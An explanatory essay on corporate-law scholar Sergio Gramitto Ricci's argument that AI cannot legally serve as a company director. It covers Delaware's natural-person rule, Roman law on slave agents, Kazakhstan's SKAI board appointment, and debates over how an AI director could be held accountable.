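# Sergio Alberto Gramitto Ricci on legal limits to appointing AI as company directors

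## Who is Gramitto Ricci, and what did he ask about AI in boardrooms?

Sergio Alberto Gramitto Ricci is a scholar of corporate law at Hofstra University in New York State. In *Artificial Agents in Corporate Boardrooms*, published in the Cornell Law Review in March 2020, he asked whether artificial intelligence could serve on a company's board of directors or replace the whole board. The article appeared more than two years before ChatGPT, when he could still describe the idea as "largely unexplored".

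He summarized his answer in an interview that Anat Alon-Beck, a friend from his Cornell years, conducted for Forbes in February 2021. The Wealth Advisor reposted it as *Artificial Intelligence In The Corporate Boardroom*. He said an AI cannot be a director in Delaware, the American state whose company law matters most, because the law there requires directors to be human beings. Even if a legislature removed that requirement, he does not know how anyone could effectively hold an AI director to account.

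Gramitto Ricci came to the subject through legal history. According to his CV, he advised the boards of listed companies and banks as a young lawyer in Milan, then took a doctorate at Bocconi University in 2015 under Lynn Stout, a Cornell professor of corporate law. In his dissertation, he used Roman and modern American law to examine where the corporation came from and why owners hand its management to others. He then taught at Cornell, Monash in Melbourne, the University of Missouri–Kansas City and, as a visitor, Brooklyn Law School. His current Hofstra Law faculty page lists him as an associate professor.

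Most of his work is about ordinary people as shareholders. He wrote *Citizen Capitalism* (2019) with Stout and Tamara Belinfanti. The book proposes a universal fund that would give every citizen some income from corporations and some influence over them. He has also written about what the law counts as a person, and the AI article is part of that work. He was already presenting it at Fordham in February 2018, so it was not a response to chatbots. An Ecuadorian law journal republished it in Spanish in 2024.

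### Boards, persons and Delaware

A corporation cannot deliberate or sign anything by itself, so the law entrusts its management to a board of directors, which the shareholders elect, usually at an annual meeting. The board discusses and votes. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves mergers, declares dividends and oversees the officers who run the business day to day. Shareholders do not give the board orders. If they dislike what it does, their main remedy is to elect other directors.

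In law, a natural person is a human being, and a legal person is anything the law lets hold rights and duties in its own name. The standard example of a legal person is the corporation, which can own a factory, borrow money and sue its suppliers. Both statuses depend on the law. Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2014), in *Incomplete Organizations*, point out that human beings can own property and make contracts only where the law recognises their power to do so, and that Roman law mostly did not. In Rome the basic legal unit was the family, and its oldest living male ancestor owned everything, including what his grown sons earned.

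An AI system today is software that somebody owns or rents, and it is neither a natural person nor a legal person. A legislature could make it a legal person, as legislatures did with companies, but a rule that reserves board seats for natural persons would still exclude it.

Delaware matters here because an American corporation can choose its home state, and that state's law governs dealings between its directors and shareholders wherever its offices are. More than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have chosen Delaware, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*. The report's total of 2.28 million entities includes other kinds of business besides corporations.

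Spotlight Delaware (2026) put the state's expected revenue from this trade at more than $2.1 billion. It also reported that the number of entities grew by about 130,000 in 2025, despite worries early that year about Delaware's standing. Delaware therefore has a strong interest in keeping its company law attractive, and a change to that law would affect a large part of American business at once. Gramitto Ricci calls Delaware's law "arguably the corporate law the rest of the world looks at". The "arguably" is needed because other countries have their own statutes, and some let one company sit on the board of another.

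### Two questions and three scenarios

In the article, Gramitto Ricci asks what role AI can play in boardrooms and what would follow from using it there. He uses the term "artificial agent" for an AI system that takes part in a board's decisions. The interview covers only systems that can develop their own "views" on a matter, which excludes spreadsheets and search engines.

The appeal of AI directors is easy to see in the notes to *Sergio Alberto Gramitto Ricci on Inviting Artificially Intelligent Directors into the Boardroom*, a 2024 episode of Fordham law school's podcast Bite-Sized Business Law, which include the prospect of "entirely unbiased, indefatigable members who never falter and never tire". The notes also mention agency costs, the losses that arise when people who manage other people's money look after themselves or do the job badly. A director with no career to protect and no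 friends in management might reduce these costs for shareholders.

Gramitto Ricci distinguishes three ways of bringing AI into the boardroom. In the first, AI assists the human directors. It might assess a takeover target and recommend a price before the directors vote. The AI doesn't need to be appointed, because its legal status is the same as that of a consultant's report. *The Perennial Quest for Board Independence*, an Albany Law Review article whose author discussed the topic with Gramitto Ricci, starts from this arrangement and argues that AI could make boards more independent by reducing agency costs.

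The second scenario is the hybrid board, on which humans and AI systems both decide. The AI needs a seat and a vote, so it needs a valid appointment as a director. The third scenario is replacement, in which AI systems fill every seat. Each needs an appointment, and no human director is left to outvote them.

The legal bar therefore falls between the first scenario and the other two, but the practical difference may be smaller than it looks. Gramitto Ricci fears that directors would avoid the risk of disagreeing with "uber-intelligent machines" and could be captured by the machines' views. If seven human directors received a system's recommendation at every meeting and adopted it every time, they would comply with the rule that directors be human, but the system would in effect make the decisions. A rule about who may hold the office controls titles and votes, but has much less control over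 what influences the directors.

He expects the same pressure to be more open on a hybrid board. He sees a considerable risk that human directors who favoured a decision would give way if the AI directors opposed it, even though the humans would still be answerable for the result.

### The Roman comparison

Gramitto Ricci's article begins with ancient Rome, where he says businessmen often ran joint ventures through highly intelligent slaves they owned together. These slaves had the skill to run a business but lacked full legal capacity, and their owners took the profits. A company that delegates decisions to an AI system is in a similar position, because it relies on a capable decision-maker that cannot be held legally responsible for its decisions.

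Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, trace how Roman law slowly settled who was liable for a slave's business dealings. From the second century BC, military conquest brought large numbers of slaves to Rome, and heads of families increasingly used them as business managers. Under the old civil law a contract bound only the parties who made it, so a merchant who sold grain to a slave could not sue the master, and he could not sue the slave either. The master kept the profits without being liable for the debts, though he was liable for certain wrongs the slave committed. Merchants grew reluctant to deal with other people's slaves, which eventually hurt the masters too.

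The praetors, the magistrates in charge of litigation, responded over time with six legal actions that let a creditor reach the master.

| Action | When a creditor could use it | What the master had to pay |
|---|---|---|
| *Actio exercitoria* | The slave was master of a ship | The full debt, for deals within the slave's authority |
| *Actio institoria* | The slave managed a shop or other business | The full debt, for deals within the slave's authority |
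| *Actio quod iussu* | The master ordered the particular deal, or approved it afterwards | The full debt |
| *Actio de peculio* | The slave traded with a fund of his own to administer | No more than the value of the fund |
| *Actio de in rem verso* | The deal benefited the master, even without his knowledge | No more than the benefit |
| *Actio tributoria* | The master knew that the slave was trading with goods from the fund | A share-out of those goods in which the master had no priority |

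The peculium is the fund in the rows for the *actio de peculio* and the *actio tributoria*. It remained the master's property, but the slave managed it and did business with it. If the business failed and the master had played no active part in managing it, creditors could claim only up to the value of the fund plus, as Hansmann and colleagues add, whatever he had already taken out of it. His house and farms were otherwise safe, much as a shareholder's house is today when a company goes bankrupt.

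The choice of action could change how much a creditor recovered. Suppose the peculium consists of trading goods worth 10,000 sesterces, and the slave owes 12,000 to a grain merchant and 4,000 to his own master. Under the *actio de peculio*, the master deducts his 4,000 first, and the merchant gets the remaining 6,000. Under the *actio tributoria*, the two share in proportion to their claims, so the merchant gets three-quarters of the value, or 7,500, and the master gets 2,500.

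Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci (2020), in *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses*, find that across the six actions a master's liability increased with his involvement. A master who gave an order was liable for it with everything he owned, while one who handed over a fund and stayed uninvolved risked little more than the fund. Historians disagree about which kind of liability came first, and Heine and Quintavalla think the evidence is too thin to decide. They still infer from the dispute that a lawmaker who cares most about innovation will begin by capping the owner's liability, while one who cares most about protecting outsiders will begin without a cap.

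Gramitto Ricci's word "often" claims more than the evidence supports. Hansmann and colleagues note that it is contested whether Romans commonly used the peculium for joint ventures, and Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci conclude that the Roman economy seems to have made limited use of businesses run by co-owned slaves. The legal historian Andreas Fleckner is more sceptical. In an abstract posted in Legal History Blog's *Fleckner on the Peculium* (2013), he finds no surviving source in which a peculium served to organise a larger venture. Fleckner's *Roman Business Associations* adds that the joint venture ended if the slave died, which was a practical weakness. These objections do little to weaken the comparison, which needs only a legal system that had to decide who answers for an intelligent agent without legal capacity. Rome plainly had to decide this, whether the agent had one owner or several.

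Heine and Quintavalla think AI raises a problem with the same structure as the one slavery raised. A master could not foresee or supervise everything a slave would do, and the user of an AI system cannot fully predict or control it either. In both cases the law has to divide the risk between the owner and the other party to the deal. They take seriously the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo's proposal for a "digital peculium", a fixed sum that would back an AI's transactions.

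They also point out differences between slaves and AI systems. Slaves were human beings who could think and feel, and the praetors could consider how a legal rule would affect a slave's conduct. Masters also used incentives, sometimes promising a slave freedom if the fund grew by a set amount. Heine and Quintavalla see no use for such incentives with an AI system, although they might work on the people who build it. Some Roman claims also depended on proving that the slave was to blame, and it is hard to say what blame would mean for software. In 2023, they also observed that slaves could do far more kinds of work than AI systems could, though that gap has since narrowed a good deal.

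Another difference, which may be the largest for a boardroom, is that directors must answer to shareholders, while the Roman actions protected outsiders who had dealt with a slave and wanted their money. A modern corporation is a legal person with its own assets, so those outsiders can sue it whoever sits on the board. But shareholders still need someone to answer to them when the board decides carelessly or disloyally. A Roman master hardly needed a lawsuit against a careless or disloyal slave, because he owned the slave. Shareholders rely on directors' legal duties, which assume that a director is someone a court can hold to them.

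## Does company law allow an AI to be a director?

Delaware law does not allow an AI to be a director. Under section 141(b) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, each member of a corporation's board "shall be a natural person", and the sentence has no exceptions. This supports Gramitto Ricci's reading. If anything, he put it too mildly when he said in an interview in The Wealth Advisor that an AI director "would not be workable" in Delaware.

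Section 141(b) sets no test of experience or intelligence, so an AI would be ineligible even if it outperformed every human director in the country. Progress in AI therefore hasn't changed this part of Gramitto Ricci's answer since 2020. Only the legislature can change the rule, as some reformers have proposed.

### A fifth director in Delaware

Shareholders of a Delaware corporation who want to give a board seat to an AI system might begin by writing permission into the charter, the founding document that a corporation files with the state. Section 141 expressly lets the charter fix the number of directors, raise the quorum or give one director more votes than another, but the sentence requiring directors to be natural persons contains no such permission. A charter may also "prescribe other qualifications for directors", but the natural reading of "other" is "additional". A corporation could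 therefore use this power to require that directors own shares or hold an engineering degree, but not to drop the requirement that they be human.

Section 141(a) offers a less obvious route. It puts the board in charge of the business unless the charter provides otherwise, in which case the board's powers and duties pass to "such person or persons" as the charter names. That phrase omits the word "natural". An AI is not a legal person of any kind today, so it could not receive the powers, but a company probably could. The wording seems wide enough for a charter to give some or all of the board's powers to the AI's developer, which could then let the AI make the decisions. That would bring the AI closer to control than one of five board seats would, without it having to be a director.

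It is uncertain how far a Delaware court would let a charter go in this direction. Whoever receives the board's powers under such a charter also takes on its duties. Delaware takes a similar approach to close corporations, a form for businesses with few shareholders. Under the Delaware Code's *Management by stockholders* (2017), the charter of a close corporation may let the stockholders run the business without a board, but they then carry all the liabilities of directors.

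Legal personality would not make the AI eligible for the fifth seat, because the rule also excludes banks and all other corporations, which already have it. The rule excludes the developer as well, so the shareholders cannot avoid it by electing the developer and having it vote as its AI recommends.

Legal personality might matter more under section 141(a). If an AI were legally a person, a charter could perhaps name it directly as the holder of the board's powers. This is an inference from the wording, but it suggests that a legislature should be careful about granting AI systems personality for an unrelated purpose, such as holding a bank account. It might unintentionally allow them to run corporations, even if the natural-person rule did not change.

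An AI also cannot join the committees that do much of a board's detailed work, such as those on audit or pay, because section 141(c) requires every committee to consist of directors. It is less clear whether an AI could be an officer, such as the chief executive or treasurer. Section 142, which governs officers, does not expressly require them to be natural persons, but it refers to several offices held by "the same person", so an AI without legal personality would have trouble there too.

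### What happens to the AI's vote

Suppose the company still lists the AI as its fifth director and counts its vote. Under the DGCL's default rules, a majority of the total number of directors makes a quorum, and a majority of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum makes the decision. The quorum is three whether the total is five seats or four valid directors. If the AI is not a director, neither its presence nor its vote counts, which may lead to results the company does not expect.

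| Who attends | Vote as the company counts it | Vote of the humans alone | Result under the statute's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four humans and the AI | 4–1 in favour, with the AI in favour | 3–1 | The motion passes anyway |
| Four humans and the AI | 3–2 in favour, with the AI in favour | 2–2 | The motion fails |
| Three humans and the AI | 2–2, with the AI against | 2–1 | The motion passes, though the company recorded a defeat |
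| Two humans and the AI | 3–0 in favour | 2–0 | No quorum, so the board cannot act |

If the motion was to sell a factory, a shareholder who opposed the sale could argue that the board never approved it. Courts may be able to uphold a defective decision, particularly when a buyer has relied on it, so an invalid vote would not always undo the sale, but it would still give someone grounds to sue. The board could avoid the problem by having its human directors vote separately and recording only that result. Similarly, a decision made without a meeting needs every member's written consent, and the four human consents are enough without the AI's.

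The company could avoid this by electing a fifth human who always votes as the AI recommends, and its charter could give that director extra votes. Any objection would then have to rest on the director's duties. In the Fortune article *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ mentions a milder practice, in which boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is usually the chair's job. On the four-human board above, a two–two split would legally end only when one of the humans changed sides.

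### Where a company can be a director

When asked about countries that let one company serve as a director of another, Gramitto Ricci replied that even there "human beings would ultimately sit in the boardrooms". This is plausible as a description of practice. A company needs a person to attend meetings for it, and the people who send that person are usually the company's own directors.

A statute can guarantee a human presence by requiring every board to have at least one human member, or by requiring a corporate director to name a human representative who attends for it. If a statute does neither, Gramitto Ricci's claim depends on what kind of company serves as director.

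In a country that allows corporate directors without conditions, a company called Alpha could appoint another company, Beta, to its board. If Beta is a Delaware corporation, its own directors must be human, and the chain of responsibility ends with them. But they need not take part in Alpha's decisions. They could meet four times a year and leave a software system to submit Beta's votes on Alpha's business. Gramitto Ricci would then be wrong about who takes part in Alpha's decisions, even though the chain does end with humans. If Beta's law also allowed corporate directors, Beta's director could be another company, and we would have to look for humans on that company's board. Delaware's proposed Artificial Intelligence Company, a new kind of business entity that an AI agent could manage, might end such a chain without a human manager.

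Granting AI systems legal personality would also have a different effect in countries that allow companies to be directors. When Alon-Beck asked Gramitto Ricci to imagine a hybrid board, her question assumed that AI systems had legal personality and that legal persons could be directors. Neither assumption holds in Delaware. The second holds in countries that allow corporate directors, so granting an AI legal personality there might be enough to make it eligible, unless the statute required a human representative or allowed only particular kinds of legal person to be directors. His answer is therefore much firmer for Delaware than for those countries.

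Kazakhstan has both rules. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, an analysis for the Central Asian law firm Unicase, quotes Article 54(1) of the national law on joint-stock companies, under which a board member "may only be a natural person". The Astana International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own company rules, allows legal entities to be directors. Whether legal personality would help an AI become a director could therefore depend on which regime the company chose.

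### AI systems that attend as observers

An AI can attend board meetings as an observer rather than a director. Observers may listen and speak but cannot vote. Section 141 does not mention them, so the natural-person rule does not apply to them. When Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, announced in 2014 that an AI called VITAL had joined its board, VITAL was legally an observer.

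International Holding Company, an investment group in Abu Dhabi, used the accurate title from the start. According to Ospanov, it created the post of "AI Observer" for Aiden Insight, a system from the Abu Dhabi company G42. Aiden follows the discussion as it happens, identifies the main themes and offers analysis and recommendations. Lloyds Banking Group has taken a more cautious step. In April 2026 it became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge that an AI agent supports its boardroom work. Its directors reportedly use the agent to plan agendas and prepare for meetings.

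Pippa Begg, whose company Board Intelligence builds AI software for boards, told Birchall that AI might one day interrupt a meeting to disagree, but that giving it a formal legal vote would be "a dangerous leap". Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors at the search firm Odgers, knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, though he calls this "very uncommon".

### SKAI and the Kazakh state fund

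The best-documented case is in Kazakhstan, where in September 2025 the government elected an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the country's sovereign wealth fund. The fund is a state holding company that controls much of the country's oil, gas, uranium, railways and electricity grid. The government is its only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs the board.

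In its announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), the fund Samruk-Kazyna presents SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. The system uses a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and analyses the fund's internal rules and every board decision since 2008. It runs in a closed network on a supercomputer in Kazakhstan so the fund's information stays in the country. The fund expected it to make the board's work more transparent and its decisions better reasoned. According to Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025), SKAI's vote would extend to strategic and financial matters.

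SKAI took part in its first meeting on 17 October 2025, when the board reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year. The fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, said that SKAI "voted on all the items". Its vote could have broken a three–three tie, since the board had six human members that day, according to the membership dates in Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of the fund's report for 2025.

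The legal difficulty is Article 54(1). When an association of minority shareholders raised the matter, the fund relied on a separate statute that applies only to it. Article 8(1) of that statute provides for a board made up of a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder, the government. In effect, the fund argued that the government may elect anyone it likes. Ospanov answers that Article 8(1) establishes only who elects the board, not who is eligible to serve on it. The same statute keeps general company law in force for the fund unless it provides otherwise, and it contains no eligibility rule. If Article 8(1) did displace the general rule, the government could presumably also elect a company to the board, which Kazakh law does not otherwise allow.

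Ospanov says he is not contesting the appointment itself, but his reasoning leaves the fund little defence. Birchall reports that the country's financial regulator has gone further and said the appointment breaches national law.

Ospanov's main concern is how SKAI's presence affects the board's decisions. Kazakh law forbids board members to delegate their functions. SKAI cannot collect its own papers or sign a ballot, so a human operator has to upload the documents, set up its participation and perhaps sign for it. A court could regard that as delegation. Voting by post raises the quorum problem from the Delaware example. A postal vote is valid only if the ballots that arrive in time make a quorum, and it is unclear whether SKAI's ballot counts. Large sums are at stake because the board decides on share prices and buy-backs, purchases of 10% or more of other companies, and borrowing worth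 1% or more of the fund's equity. Ospanov advises investors who deal with the fund to get a written promise of compensation in case a court strikes down a decision in which SKAI took part.

A lawsuit is still unlikely. By his account, only a shareholder, or a board member who missed the meeting or voted against the decision, can challenge a board decision under the company law. The fund's only shareholder is the government, which put SKAI on the board. Investors could lose money if a decision were overturned, but these provisions give them no right to bring a challenge. A natural-person rule has limited force when the people entitled to enforce it in court support the appointment, which helps explain how SKAI could keep its seat after the regulator objected.

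The fund told the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) in September 2025 that SKAI had joined its board as an independent director, but its report for 2025 lists SKAI only as a member, separate from the four independent directors. The exchange still seems to count SKAI as part of the board. KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) puts the board at "eight people", which matches the fund's own list only if SKAI is included.

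The most cautious wording is in a draft prospectus that the fund's railway company, Kazakhstan Temir Zholy, filed in Hong Kong in 2026. Its chapter on the fund, HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, describes SKAI as an additional member "on a pilot basis". Companies word prospectuses carefully because investors may sue over a misleading one. But calling the appointment a pilot does not cure the legal defect, because Article 54(1), as Ospanov quotes it, makes no exception for pilots.

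SKAI has since lost its most prominent supporter. *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026) reports that investigators detained Zhakupov on 11 November 2026 on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. On 1 December the government replaced him with Zhenis Kassymbek, a former mayor of Astana. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev ordered a plan to reform the fund within a month. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that Tokayev complained of ineffective boards of directors but also wanted the fund to lead in adopting advanced technology. SKAI's place in these plans is unclear. The government can end any board member's term early, so it could remove SKAI without waiting for a court to decide whether SKAI was ever a director.

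## Could an AI owe a director's duties and answer for breaking them?

A legislature that repealed the natural-person rule could declare in the same bill that AI directors owe the same duties as human directors. Making an AI answer for a breach would be harder, because in Delaware the most serious breaches depend on what a director knew, and the sanctions work on people with money, careers and reputations to lose. Gramitto Ricci's doubts about holding an AI to account are largely justified, but he overstates how accountable human directors are in practice.

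### What directors owe

Directors owe fiduciary duties, the obligations of people who manage property for others. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and decide diligently. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests before their own. A director who owns a warehouse, for example, may not conceal that fact and vote for the company to rent it at twice the market price.

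Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on adequate information and without a personal stake, even if it turns out badly. Directors are liable for carelessness only if it amounts to gross negligence. Langenbucher (2025), in *Ownership and Trust*, describes an exchange in which the law trusts directors' judgment and in return expects them to "own" their decisions.

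Directors must also oversee the company. This obligation is part of their duty of loyalty and is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware decision. As Pierluigi Matera explains in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), directors can break it by failing to set up a system that reports legal and safety problems to them, or by consciously ignoring the one they have. Courts examine directors' oversight more closely when the risk is critical to the business.

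Shareholders have to prove bad faith, which is difficult. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing's board created a safety committee, and managers presented safety risks at every board meeting. In January 2024 a door plug still blew out of a Boeing jet in midair. Shareholders sued, alleging that the directors had ignored warnings, but a Delaware judge dismissed their oversight claims on 13 August 2026. According to *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026), even gross negligence is not enough for oversight liability, because "directors must know that they were not discharging their fiduciary obligations".

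That test would be hard to apply to an AI director, because a court would have to decide whether software knew it was failing in its duty. The court might learn from logs what information the system received, but that would be far from enough to prove bad faith.

Shareholders usually enforce these duties through a derivative suit, which they bring on the corporation's behalf, so any damages go to the corporation. Courts can also block a transaction, and shareholders can normally remove a director without giving a reason. They could remove an AI director too, but Gramitto Ricci's argument depends on whether removal would matter to the AI.

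### Conscience and consciousness

In his interview in The Wealth Advisor, Gramitto Ricci argues that people are "more accountable" because they have a conscience, which makes them deal with the value of their actions, and consciousness, which lets them anticipate and experience the effects. He assumes that AI systems so far have neither, and warns that using them to make board decisions could leave a "void of accountability".

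Alon-Beck asked Gramitto Ricci whether compulsory insurance would make up for an AI director's lack of accountability. He answered that insurance could repair harm but would not prevent it, and that accountability requires both. A policy might pay a company $30 million after its AI director approved a ruinous purchase, but the prospect of that payment would not have made the AI more careful. He added that accountability may involve more than repair and prevention, since a person with a conscience also has to face whether the decision was right.

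She then asked what would happen if an AI did develop a conscience and consciousness. He replied that it might then also suffer, and that no benefit from using AI could justify that risk. He also fears that relations between humans and artificial beings could become exploitative, which recalls the Roman slaves at the start of his article. On his view, an AI without consciousness cannot be an accountable director, and nobody should risk using one that has it.

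The first half of this argument conflates forecasting the effects of a decision with experiencing them. Forecasting does not seem to need consciousness, and AI systems already do it. But an unconscious system cannot experience those effects or dread a lawsuit, which matters because the threat of liability prevents harm only if somebody wants to avoid being held liable. The claim that conscious beings are "more accountable" also does not establish that an AI's decisions leave an accountability void, since the people who chose, built or supervised the AI might answer for them.

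The second half has little to do with boards. If no benefit could justify the risk of an AI suffering, a conscious AI should not drive a lorry or answer customers' emails either, and Gramitto Ricci accepts that his objection reaches beyond corporate governance. The objection is also absolute, so a reader who thinks a small risk of suffering could be worth a large benefit, as people seem to think when they have children, can reject it and still accept everything he says about accountability.

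### Three humans, two AIs and a lost deal

Suppose that three humans and two AIs sit on a hybrid board of the kind that worries Gramitto Ricci, and that the law recognizes the AIs as legal persons and valid directors. The company can buy a smaller rival for $100 million. The humans think the rival is worth $130 million, but the AIs oppose the purchase. If all five vote as they think, the board approves it by three votes to two. If one human gives way to the AIs, the purchase fails by the same margin, and if all three do, the minutes record a unanimous refusal. Another company then buys the rival, which proves to be worth $130 million, and the shareholders want to know who will compensate for the $30 million gain their company missed.

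The humans legally made the decision, since their three votes were enough to settle it either way. But they would have bought the rival without the AIs, so the AIs decided the outcome in practice.

The shareholders would struggle to recover the money from anyone. Turning down an acquisition is an ordinary business decision, and the human directors can say they listened to a capable colleague. If they stopped thinking for themselves, they may have been grossly negligent, but the charter may have waived damages for that, leaving only a claim of bad faith. The AIs could be defendants, since the example makes them legal persons, but they would have nothing to pay with unless the law required them to hold assets or insurance. The company might sue the developer under its contract, but a sound system can still give advice that turns out to be wrong.

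Gramitto Ricci says that in this situation the human directors "would be accountable". They might lose their seats, but they would probably pay nothing.

### How often human directors pay

Delaware law gives directors several layers of financial protection. The provisions are in sections 102 and 145 of the Delaware Code's corporation law.

| Protection | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
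| Waiver in the charter, section 102(b)(7) | Damages for careless decisions | Disloyalty, bad faith, knowing breaches of the law, improper personal gain |
| Payment by the company in most suits, section 145(a) | Legal costs, judgments, fines and settlements | Directors who did not act in good faith |
| Payment by the company in derivative suits, section 145(b) | Legal costs | Damages, and also costs if the director loses, unless the court allows them |
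| Insurance, section 145(g) | Liabilities within the policy, even those the company may not pay itself | Whatever the policy excludes or its limit does not reach |

The waiver also covers anyone to whom the charter gives the board's powers. So if a charter could put an AI's developer in charge of a corporation, it could also spare the developer from paying damages for carelessness.

Black, Cheffins and Klausner, in *Outside Director Liability* (2006), looked for cases in which outside directors of public companies (those who are not also managers) had paid damages or legal costs with their own money. They found thirteen in 25 years, and only one followed a trial, the *Van Gorkom* case of 1985. After the accounting scandals at WorldCom and Enron, twelve WorldCom directors paid a total of $24.75 million and ten Enron directors paid a total of $14.5 million, but both companies were bankrupt,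 which is when insurance is most likely to run out. *Liability Risk for Outside Directors*, a companion article, finds that such payments are also rare in other countries, despite large differences in their laws.

Those figures are twenty years old, but a recent case fits the pattern. Meta shareholders sued Mark Zuckerberg and other directors for at least $7 billion over privacy violations at Facebook. It was the first *Caremark* case to reach trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026), and it settled in July 2025 after one day of testimony. The directors' insurance covers the whole $190 million settlement, which Insurance Journal (2025) puts at 3% of the damages sought.

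This is a problem for Gramitto Ricci's reply about insurance. If a policy that pays afterwards cannot make an AI accountable, it is hard to see how it makes Meta's directors accountable. He could answer that the human directors still have a conscience, and Black and colleagues give him some support. They conclude that outside directors who perform poorly mainly risk lost time, aggravation and damage to their reputation, none of which an AI without consciousness would feel.

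However, a conscience does not help directors who don't understand what is happening. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, gives the example of Enron in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*. The company "hedged" against a fall in its share price through entities it had funded almost entirely with its own shares, so the protection would have failed exactly when Enron needed it. Most of the board were respectable people who apparently didn't realize this. Strine thinks they would have seen the flaw if they had asked managers to explain how the hedge worked.

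### Companies have no conscience either

Corporations can be held liable for wrongs even though they have no conscience or consciousness. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer-protection regulator, fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier agreement on users' privacy, as Claims Journal's *Meta Board Resolves Investors' Privacy Claims for $190 Million* (2025) recounts. A legislature could similarly require an AI director to hold a fund, like the digital peculium, and let courts fine the director.

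But a fine changes a company's conduct because it hurts people, such as shareholders whose shares lose value and managers who may lose their jobs. An AI's fund would work the same way only if losing it hurt the people who designed, supplied or chose the AI. The comparison with companies also suits claims by outsiders, who can sue the company anyway, better than claims by shareholders. When directors harm the company itself, shareholders who made it pay would only be moving their own money around.

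To protect outsiders, Strine would make companies strictly liable, at least at first, for harm their AI causes, so victims would not have to prove fault. He says a company's ignorance of how its AI works should be "the exact opposite of a defense". If the company that used the AI had no human managers, liability would pass up the chain of ownership until it reached a well-funded entity with human investors and a human governing body. Strine's position is close to Gramitto Ricci's in that he wants a human to be responsible wherever a company uses AI, and Strine's argument does not depend on a theory of consciousness.

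### Li's artificial fiduciaries

In *Artificial Fiduciaries*, the legal scholar Zhaoyi Li (2024) rejects the idea that a director has to resemble a human being. Li borrows Eugene Volokh's point about AI judges, that society needs compassionate judgment rather than compassionate judges. On this view, an AI's suitability as a director depends on whether it can achieve the law's aims for the role, regardless of what it feels. Li would let AI systems serve as independent directors alongside humans, and asks Delaware to change its law to allow this.

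In *Bots as Corporate Directors*, Heminway (2026) sets out how the duties would change. The duty of care would depend on the quality and sources of the training data, the people who enter it, and the procedures for selecting and evaluating the AI. The AI's output would still have to meet a standard of conduct. The duty of loyalty would require impartial coders, varied data and protection for the company's secrets. AI directors would be a minority, with term limits and rules for renewing their contracts. Shareholders would gain a statutory right to sue them.

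Testing and correcting an AI partly answer Gramitto Ricci's point about prevention, since they could prevent harm even if the AI has no fear of punishment. A company can test an AI on thousands of past decisions before appointing it, which it cannot do with a human candidate, and it can correct or replace a system that performs badly.

Li's proposal is weaker on who answers afterwards. Most of the new standards are duties for coders, suppliers and the people who hire them, so they would make humans accountable for the AI, not the AI itself. A right to sue the AI is worth little unless it has money, and if the money comes from insurance, Gramitto Ricci's objection applies again. Putting AIs in a minority does not prevent deference either, since they were a minority in the example above and their view still prevailed. Li recognises the danger of "super directors" who dominate a board and hopes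 that transparency and clear guidelines will contain it. Heminway admires the article but is not persuaded to recommend an AI colleague to the boards she serves on or advises.

### Bruner on loyalty and oversight

Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia thinks Delaware's courts would resist AI directors even if the technology were good enough. In *Artificially Intelligent Boards and the Future of Delaware Corporate Law* (2022), Bruner points out that Delaware relies heavily on the duty of loyalty, which a court of equity applies to the particular facts of each case. A judge asks what directors knew, whose interests they served and whether they acted in good faith. Those questions are hard to apply to software. Bruner also doubted that AI could, in the foreseeable future, do everything a board does. That prediction looks much less safe now, but the argument about loyalty does not depend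 on it.

Part of the duty of loyalty may be easier to apply to an AI than Bruner's argument suggests. Section 144 of the corporation law protects a deal in which a director has an interest if, among other routes, the disinterested directors properly approve it. A director is not disinterested if they have a financial, professional or other relationship with someone who stands to gain, and a reasonable observer would expect that relationship to impair their objectivity. If the board were voting on whether to renew its contract with an AI director's developer, a court could probably discount the AI's vote without examining its motives. It would be much harder to detect that a developer had quietly trained the system to favour the developer's other products. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) notes that conflicts of interest "may be embedded in the systems".

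Bruner expects oversight to develop differently. *Caremark* requires a good-faith effort to adopt a reasonable monitoring system, and what is reasonable depends partly on cost. If AI finds more fraud for less money than human auditors do, directors may eventually have a duty to use it. Siebecker goes further in *Quantum AI and the Future of Corporate Law*, arguing that directors who have such tools may no longer deserve a standard that holds them liable only for gross negligence or an "utter failure" of oversight.

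The Boeing ruling suggests that Delaware's judges are unlikely to require boards to use AI soon. Shareholders could not hold directors liable merely for choosing human auditors over a better AI. They would have to show that the directors knew their monitoring was inadequate and did nothing. If Bruner is right, Delaware could one day require boards to use AI while still refusing it a seat. The two rules would be consistent because humans would still owe the duty.

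### What binds directors who use AI today

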